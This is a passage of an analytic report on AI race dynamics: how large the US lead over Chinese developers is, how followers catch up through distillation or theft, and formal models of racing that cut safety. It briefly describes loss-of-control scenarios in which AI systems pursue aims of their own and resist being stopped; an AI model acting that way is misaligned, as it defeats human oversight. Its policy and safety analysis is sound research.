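# Does it matter who leads in AI? The size of the lead, the leader's country and how the leader is governed

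## The question and what an answer would have to show

Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much it matters which developer is ahead when the technology becomes powerful enough to reshape economies and armies. The question is whether the world would be better off with a lead of twelve months or one month, with an American leader or a Chinese one, and with a board, a state or the developer's own scientists having the final say over its work.

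### Three facts about the leader

The *lead* is how many months the runner-up is behind the leading developer. If the runner-up will need until June to match what the leader could do in January, the lead is five months. A *company lead* is the gap to the next developer anywhere, and a *national lead* is the gap to the best developer in a rival country. The national lead is always at least as long as the company lead, because the rival country's best developer is either the runner-up or behind it.

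The distinction matters in practice. Suppose an American company is one month ahead of another American company and eight months ahead of anyone in China. If it stops for three months to run safety tests, it falls behind its American rival, but the United States keeps first place. If a law stops every American developer for the same three months, the company stays one month ahead of its rival and the United States is still five months ahead of China.

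In early December 2026, the leading AI developers are all American. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47. These scores and the ranking come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026). Anthropic took first place from Google only in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

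The leader's country matters mainly because of the leader's *home state*, the government that has legal power over a developer because the developer works from its territory. The home state can stay the same even when the leading developer changes. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If China took the lead, the leading company would be hard to predict, but it would answer to the Chinese government.

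How the leader is governed covers both final control and transparency, which are often confused. *Final control* is the power to overrule everyone else on whether and how a developer builds and uses its AI. It may sit with a board, a founder, a minister or, in principle, the scientists who do the work. *Transparency* means letting outsiders see something, and a company that hid nothing could still be under one person's final control. It matters what outsiders are shown, because a developer can publish its safety tests while keeping its training methods secret, or show a regulator capabilities that it hides from the public.

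### Four ways the leader could matter

These facts about a developer matter to other people only if they change the odds of something that affects everyone. Most of the argument is about four catastrophes. Barnett and Scher (2025) use almost the same four to compare futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose policy team favours an international halt to frontier AI.

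*Loss of control* is a catastrophe in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people cannot stop them. The leader matters here because its decisions, and the time it believes it has, determine how much safety work is done before the most dangerous systems are built.

*Concentration of power* means that one person, group or state gains so much power through AI that no one else can check it. Barnett and Scher use a wider category, lock-in, which covers any harmful values or conditions that become permanent. Their main example is a stable global dictatorship.

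*War between states* could come from the race itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state might risk even nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to overrule all others. They are not sure a state would do so, because both leading countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to bomb a data centre to prevent it.

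*Misuse by others* covers terrorists, criminals and careless users who get hold of a powerful system and do great harm with it, for instance by making a biological weapon. The danger here is that AI spreads too widely, through theft or through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on each of these risks:

| Future | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
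|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Companies lead, with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | Washington races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | States hold each other back by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

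The ratings are two researchers' judgements, not the output of a model, and they already preferred the future that scores best. A reader with more faith in American institutions would rate the National Project's risk of lock-in lower. But the trade-off in the table depends little on the researchers' preferences. Moving from the first row to the second puts powerful AI in few hands instead of many, which lowers the risk of misuse from high to low and raises the risks of war and lock-in from medium to high. The risk of losing control stays the same. Anyone who claims that a certain leader would make the world "safer" therefore has to specify which risks that leader would reduce.

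### Karnofsky's question

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much we should value transformative AI being developed first in country A rather than country B, first by company A rather than company B, or five years sooner or later than it otherwise would be. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

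He called these medium-run outcomes, and kept them apart from long-run ones such as a near-ideal world, a near-worst one, or one that AI systems run for aims of their own. Who leads is worth caring about because of what it does to the chances of the long-run outcomes. Written out, the comparison is a sum over those outcomes:

value of A leading − value of B leading = Σ [P(outcome if A leads) − P(outcome if B leads)] × value of the outcome

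An answer needs both probabilities and values, and people who agree on one can still disagree about who should lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having A lead rather than B lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points and raises the chance of loss of control by three. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should want A to lead, but someone who thinks loss of control is twice as bad should want B, because the three-point rise then counts as six. Karnofsky listed how to value long-run outcomes as a separate open question, and complained that most people who had thought about it committed fully to one ethical system.

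The probabilities are just as hard to estimate. A fair comparison of countries has to hold the size of the lead and the form of control fixed, and no real-world comparison does. Anthropic and the maker of Kimi differ in home country, ownership and position in the race. If one is more careful than the other today, that alone doesn't show which difference is responsible.

Karnofsky still thought the stakes justified a serious attempt. He guessed that if researchers could show that one of these medium-run outcomes was clearly good for the long run, funders could productively spend billions of dollars on making it more likely, though he wanted the bet to look at least somewhat robust first. Open Philanthropy had tried a rough spreadsheet model of the problem. He estimated that fewer than 20 people across all multi-person organisations focused full-time on questions like those on his list, which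 also included the difficulty of AI safety and the likely speed of AI progress. The literature has since grown, but Barnett and Scher, who catalogued about 400 research questions in 2025, still listed measuring the American lead among the ones they thought especially important.

### Competition and caution

In 2021, a few months before the list, Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?* described two outlooks that incline people towards different answers.

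In the *competition frame*, what matters most is who makes the key decisions. If transformative AI arrives first in one country, that country's government will decide whether and how to regulate a flood of new technologies, and the people who run the leading developer will have unusual influence over those decisions. On this view, the right people must therefore develop it first. A later overview, Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, explains why a small lead could be enough. If AI packs hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months, a developer a few months ahead of its rivals has technology that is in effect hundreds of years ahead of theirs. The size of this advantage depends on how much AI speeds up progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a milder forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold acceleration. At that rate, a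 six-month lead is worth about five years of ordinary progress, which is a large advantage but far smaller than one of hundreds of years.

The *caution frame* focuses on how and when advanced AI arrives. The worst outcomes it considers would harm everyone, including the winners. AI systems might pursue aims of their own, or rivals with advanced AI might fight or race to control as much of the future as they can. In this frame, everyone must slow down, which takes coordination because each developer, acting alone, has a reason to hurry. Karnofsky's examples of cautious action include conferences modelled on Pugwash, where people from hostile countries meet to lower the risk of war, and discouraging governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research.

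An action that helps in one frame can do harm in the other. More money for AI in a democratic country makes it more likely that a democracy will lead. It also means dangerous systems arrive sooner, and it gives other countries a reason to spend more, which leaves less time for safety work everywhere. Likewise, a campaign for restraint has the most effect on the developers and governments that listen to it, and these may well be the ones that someone focused on competition would want in front. If only they slow down, the lead passes to a developer or government that ignored the campaign.

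The view of AI as a competition has considerable influence in practice. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In July 2026, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because, it argued, Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the policy, but its argument could still be right. A cautious person could accept it if having fewer developers near the front meant less pressure on the leader to hurry, or reject it on the grounds that tighter controls would make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

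Karnofsky noted in the 2021 essay that one might favour haste now so that one country gains a clear enough lead to take its time later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays made a widely read case for American leadership, similarly argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. This report uses *spending the lead* to mean slowing capability work to do safety work while still staying ahead.

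Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs several things to go well in sequence. The United States has to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, then pressure China into a safety agreement or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also has to care enough about safety to use its advantage this way. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Aschenbrenner feared superintelligence in the hands of a dictatorship, but on this view a monopoly carries that risk whichever country holds it. A lead may still be useful for safety, but we can't judge that from its size alone without considering who holds it and what they want.

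Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, because helping the good side win is more exciting and pays better than avoiding a disaster nobody intends. Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes a listener who accepts that AI will be powerful, misses the part about danger, and rushes to make sure the right people build it first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, which he declined to name. His argument explains why people might hold the competition frame for bad reasons, but the frame could still be correct.

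A better way to choose between the two frames would be to find out how hard it is to build AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend, a problem known as alignment. If alignment is easy, whoever gets there first will probably be able to use the technology as they wish, and their identity is most of what matters. If it is very hard, a hurried developer loses control whatever its country. In 2021 Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and the rest were spread in between. Estimates this far apart are little help in deciding how much weight to give each frame.

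The competition frame also needs a way to recognise good decision-makers. In the later overview on Cold Takes, Karnofsky described two people who each aim to build transformative AI before the other, for the good of the world. He suggested putting more trust in developers that show they are willing to hurt their own chances of leading to lower the risk for everyone. The test is sensible, but a developer that keeps passing it may lose its lead.

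Even someone who is sure which country should lead still has to show that pushing it forward would help. Karnofsky thought it arguably clear that non-authoritarian countries would be better leaders than authoritarian ones, but he was still nervous about campaigns to persuade American policymakers of AI's importance. Such a campaign might produce a national project focused on little except speed. Other governments might then start similar projects, and some of them could find it easier than the United States to mobilise huge sums of public money quickly. The push could then leave the United States less likely to lead than before.

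## How large the leads are and how quickly they disappear

On public tests in 2026, the best Chinese models mostly trailed the American frontier (the highest score any model had reached) by four to eight months. News reports that year put the gap at 9%, 6% and 3%, and one Chinese model briefly topped a popular coding ranking. These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

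### Measuring a lead in months

The usual method is *date-matching*. An analyst takes the follower's best score today, finds when the leader first reached it, and counts the months in between:

lead = today's date − date the leader first reached the follower's present score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures leads in time using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score. On 20 April 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. Kimi K2.6's score is just under 5% lower. The first American model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

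The percentage looks small because no serious model scores near zero. GPT-4 already scored about 126 in March 2023. The top score rose by about 33 points over the next three years, and the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro is almost a quarter of that increase.

Date-matching also involves some judgement. Scores jump when new models come out, so the leader rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score. An analyst can match the follower to the next leading model above it, which understates the gap, or to the one below, which overstates it. For Kimi K2.6, matching upwards gives five months, and matching downwards, to GPT-5 Pro of October 2025, gives more than six. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores and compare those. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since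 September 2024. At that rate the gap is between six and seven months, though automated AI research could change the rate.

### What the measurements found

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and was never below four months.

Most of the 2026 figures compare open-weight models with closed ones instead. This is a reasonable stand-in for the national lead, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. Its method favors the open models, because it counts one as level with an older closed model unless the closed model was clearly better. If the open model has to score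 strictly higher, the gap is six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of two government bodies that run their own tests, measures hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated corporate networks, then compared release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network attacks it only matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests.

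The American testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows a technique from school examinations. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results across cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to Z.ai's June model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch has since measured Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, on cyber tests alone.

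| Measured by | Follower | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 if stricter |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
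| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

These numbers show no clear trend. On cyber, AISI's gap of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten it measured through most of 2025. Epoch's general measure of the gap for open models rose slightly, from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in 2026. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

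The estimated lead can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of formula. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI got eight months from a suite it had committed to in advance, which included tests the public can't see. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. CAISI is part of the American government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, noting that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap where CAISI showed a widening one. That is a fair reason to want a second source, but two months later CAISI put GLM-5.2 only six months behind, which is hard to explain if CAISI simply wanted to make China look weak.

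### Percentages, votes and computing power

The percentages in the news are much harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap for March, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These figures probably come from different tests, since as a single series they would mean that the gap more than tripled between March and May and then shrank by two-thirds by October. By December, the Artificial Analysis scores of 65 and 47 put the best Chinese model 28% behind, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that the index had recently added tests on which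 Chinese models do worse.

A lead measured in percentage points also depends on how hard the test is. On graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. When scores are close to 100%, a better model has little room to pull ahead. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single set of benchmarks for all historical models, since every benchmark is a product of its era.

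Arena ranks models by user preference, with people voting between answers from competing models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of the same model's hacking ability, in which it had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Both results can be right, because a model can please programmers on everyday work and still be far behind on the hardest tasks, which matter more for a contest over dangerous capabilities.

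Computing power is a poor measure of a lead because it shows what a developer can attempt more than what it has achieved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as many arithmetic operations to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release.

### The lead among American developers

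American developers often overtake one another for first place. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Over the following 28 months, 17 models held first place by Epoch AI's count, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

A model typically holds first place for seven weeks, but its successor often comes from the same company, so a company can lead for longer. Epoch's release dates and scores show OpenAI in first place without a break from 16 April 2025, when it released o3, until 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI replaced its own best model three times in those seven months. Some of these changes are smaller than the index's margin of error, so any single one is weak evidence. At the end of 2026, Anthropic is three points ahead of both OpenAI and Google on the Artificial Analysis index, which is probably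 a lead of weeks.

A follower can lose a high ranking just as fast. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates compare models that testers can get hold of. Developers may keep their strongest models to themselves for months, for safety or commercial reasons, so the true lead is

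true lead = public lead + months the leader holds back − months the follower holds back

Suppose, hypothetically, that the public gap is seven months, the American leader holds its best model back for five months before release, and the Chinese follower holds its own back for two. The true gap is then ten months. Epoch warns that its open-weight estimate probably understates the gap for this reason.

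Comparing only generally available models can understate the American lead. CAISI's July tests included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. It scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model tested, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Without Mythos Preview, the American lead on that test would have appeared to be 20 percentage points instead of 36.

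Public releases can overstate or understate one company's lead over another. Two American developers may both be holding models back, and the one that is second in public could be first in private. A government needs access to the companies' unreleased models to know which one is ahead.

### How followers catch up

A *fast follower* is a developer that catches up cheaply by copying, stealing or building on the leader's work. There is little evidence on how many months each of these methods saves.

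Published research lets rivals skip the failed experiments that came before a success. Nobody seems to have measured separately how much this affects the gap. Leaders also learn from their rivals' papers, and China accounts for 41% of top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is better documented. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation that month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. The Decoder argues that K3's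 weak cyber results support the allegations, but a shortage of chips or different priorities could also explain those results.

The best clue to the size of the effect is what happened when distillation became harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that Z.ai then hoped to release the model by the end of the year. This account, from a single anonymous source, suggests that the safeguards helped delay one model by weeks or a few months. Z.ai still released an improved smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

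Open weights help everyone behind both the United States and China. A new entrant with enough chips to run a model like GLM-5.2 can build on it and start only months behind the frontier, and nobody can recall the copies after release. Open weights currently do little to help China catch the United States, because the best open models are Chinese.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some well-known Chinese AI leaders have returned from the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at such institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments. The count doesn't measure how much the 13 who left knew, and it doesn't cover moves between American companies,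 which affect only one company's lead over another.

Theft could have the largest effect on a lead. A rival that copied a model's trained parameters would immediately have an equally capable model, whether it had been two months behind or twelve. It would still need chips to run the model widely and researchers able to build the next one, so it could fall behind again. It is hard to estimate how much theft has narrowed past leads because successful thieves have reason to keep quiet.

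### What keeps a leader ahead

Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the tightest constraint on Chinese developers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but does not make up for the shortage of advanced ones. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. Chinese developers can raise capital too. Z.ai's market value grew about tenfold in the six months after its January 2026 listing, to $65 billion. But Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American hardware with the money they raise.

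The national gap shrank from 14 months to well under a year while American export controls were in force. Without the controls it might have closed completely, so the narrowing does not prove that they failed. Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for building Kimi K3.

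A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send American chips to a data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told reporters that the company expects losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to at least twelve. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

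A rough calculation gives the effect of such a delay on the lead. Under date-matching, a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. If Moonshot is five months behind on release day and releases every six months, its lag runs from five to eleven months and averages eight. If it releases every twelve months, its lag runs from five to seventeen months and averages eleven. Doubling the interval adds about three months to the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last one was. With less computing power, each new model would probably be further behind on release day than the last, which would add to the lag.

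The national lead should grow by less than that, because Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba may release a strong model while Moonshot is waiting. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could widen to nine months, but it treats Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3, which covers only cyber ability, as a measure of general ability. The forecasts also assume that Moonshot finds no other source of computing power, but it is already trying to rent more in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. If these efforts work, the new rule will have extended the US lead once, by a few months, and may have strengthened China's chip industry.

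## How the size of a lead changes the incentive to cut safety

When a lead lasts only weeks, as it often does among American developers, one that pauses for safety tests can lose first place, so developers have a reason to skip the tests. Economists and political scientists have modeled this pressure formally. Most agree that close races are dangerous, but they disagree about whether a longer lead always helps and whether it is safer for rivals to know how close they are.

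### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that later authors have extended or argued with. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Complete safety therefore sets a team back by one unit of capability. Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

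A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now let every team know every other team's capability, and let the leader be ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ, because the runner-up now bears the risk of its own shortcuts. It holds back as long as

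s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If Δ is at most e, it chooses s = Δ/e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ is larger than e, it chooses complete safety.

The formula is easier to read in months. Suppose that complete safety would cost a team ten months. A six-month lead is then a Δ of 0.6, and a one-month lead is a Δ of 0.1. With two teams, the probability of disaster is:

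| | Six-month lead | One-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (e = 1) | 40% | 90% |
| Milder rivals (e = 0.5) | 0% | 80% |

In this model, each extra month of lead lowers the risk by ten percentage points when the rivals are bitter and by twenty when they are milder. For the milder rivals, the risk stops falling once the lead reaches five months, because the leader can then choose complete safety.

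Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also applies to each rival separately, since the leader's safety can't exceed Δ/e for any of them. Suppose an American leader has an American rival one month behind and a Chinese rival seven months behind, and complete safety again takes ten months. If the American rival minds losing only a fifth as much as it minds a disaster (e = 0.2), it limits the leader's safety to 0.5. If the Chinese rival minds losing as much as it minds a disaster (e = 1), it limits the leader's safety to 0.7. The close, fairly friendly rival therefore limits safety more than the distant, hostile one. A common rule for all American developers would remove the American rival's limit but leave the Chinese rival's.

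### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because it shrinks the lead. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The average gap between the two most capable of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their own surprise, that information increases the danger. They compared three conditions, and in each the safety level can't go above 1:

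- Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own: s = µ/(en)
- Each team knows only its own capability x: s = x/(en − e + 1)
- Everyone knows everything: s = Δ/e

The first formula comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety, ε, against the added risk. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival that would have succeeded is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

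For bitter rivals (e = 1) whose capabilities range up to twice what complete safety costs (µ = 2), the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to cut safety. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, and the danger arises mainly when every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities too, the danger arises whenever the top two are close. A wider spread of capabilities makes both situations less likely, but the chance of a close race falls more slowly than the chance that every team is weak. Knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity between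 teams is low and capability has little effect on who wins. If teams know only their own capability and it has a large effect on who wins, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is then less likely to win.

### When the better developer only probably wins

Armstrong's highest scorer wins for certain, by however small a margin. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, two states compete and luck plays a part. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, but performance now only sets the odds:

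P(state 1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small advantage in capability raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state with a capability lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20.

Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. If two states are level and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when decisiveness (m) is 2, and to 88% when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states don't know each other's capabilities, more decisive races are always riskier, unless the risk is zero. They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. Their example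 is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to speed it up.

Learning a rival's capability can weaken or strengthen the incentive to cut safety, depending on the size of the lead. If the lead is large, the runner-up sees that cutting safety would add danger and probably still not win the race, and the leader sees that it doesn't need to rush. But if the lead is small, both see that a slight cut in safety could decide the race, and each has to expect the other to make it.

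Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities run more risk than states that know only their own when m is above 6, and less risk when it is below 6. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing everyone's capabilities was typically more dangerous than knowing only one's own when rivals were most hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result belongs to the extreme case of their own model, because the states' choices and payoffs approach those in Armstrong's race as m grows without limit.

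The two models differ because luck mostly changes what happens in close races. Without luck, two states that know they are equally capable cut safety to nothing, since the slightest edge wins. Once luck matters, the same cut only slightly improves the chance of winning, and both states quickly restore their precautions. States that can't see each other's capability respond much less to luck, because the weak ones still suspect they are behind. In both models, the race is safest when no one knows even their own capability, but real developers know at least something about theirs.

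Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Secrecy had led the United States to act as if it were behind when it was ahead. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had a similar effect, but by revealing the gap rather than hiding it. It showed that the two space programmes were close, which pushed President Eisenhower to speed up the American one. These cases show that states respond to the gap they think exists. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the missile case is about building quickly, not carelessly, and the researchers picked examples that fit the theory.

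### A runner-up close enough to gamble

In Armstrong's model, a longer lead never makes the world less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a longer lead can make it less safe in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft. In their model, two states gain knowledge at an uncertain speed, and in each period each decides whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. A state that doesn't wait can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Using the more capable version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

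If enmity is only moderate, or the runner-up is so far behind that even recklessness would hardly help, the runner-up doesn't use a risky version, and the shared danger is lower than if the two were level. But if enmity is high and the runner-up is fairly capable, it does use a risky version, because it has a real chance of winning but can't do so safely. In that case the danger falls when the runner-up catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting across the grass.

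Between hostile states, then, the most dangerous lead may be one of middling length. A policy that extended a lead from one month to six could make things worse if six months was too long for the rival to win without cutting safety but too short to make it give up. The result is qualitative, so it can't show whether the present American lead over China falls in that range. It does mean that nobody can infer safety from the leader's behaviour alone, because a runner-up with lower standards might get lucky and win. In Armstrong's race, the runner-up's shortcuts don't matter because it never wins.

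Better safety techniques don't reliably solve the problem either. Stafford and colleagues find that making a risky version of a technology somewhat safer can tempt a state to use that version instead of a milder one. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help.

### How fast level competitors go

The models so far measure risk in arbitrary units. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to express the problem in months in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If none happens, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that reaches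 the end of the takeoff earlier has better odds of winning it.

The central quantity, V or the value of a month, is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. If V is 1%, an extra month lowers it by 0.01. Delay helps because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, and over most of the range it helps more when labs are moving fast. Labs therefore keep slowing down until V falls to a hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which they will accept another month of delay. Gan derives the hurdle in three steps.

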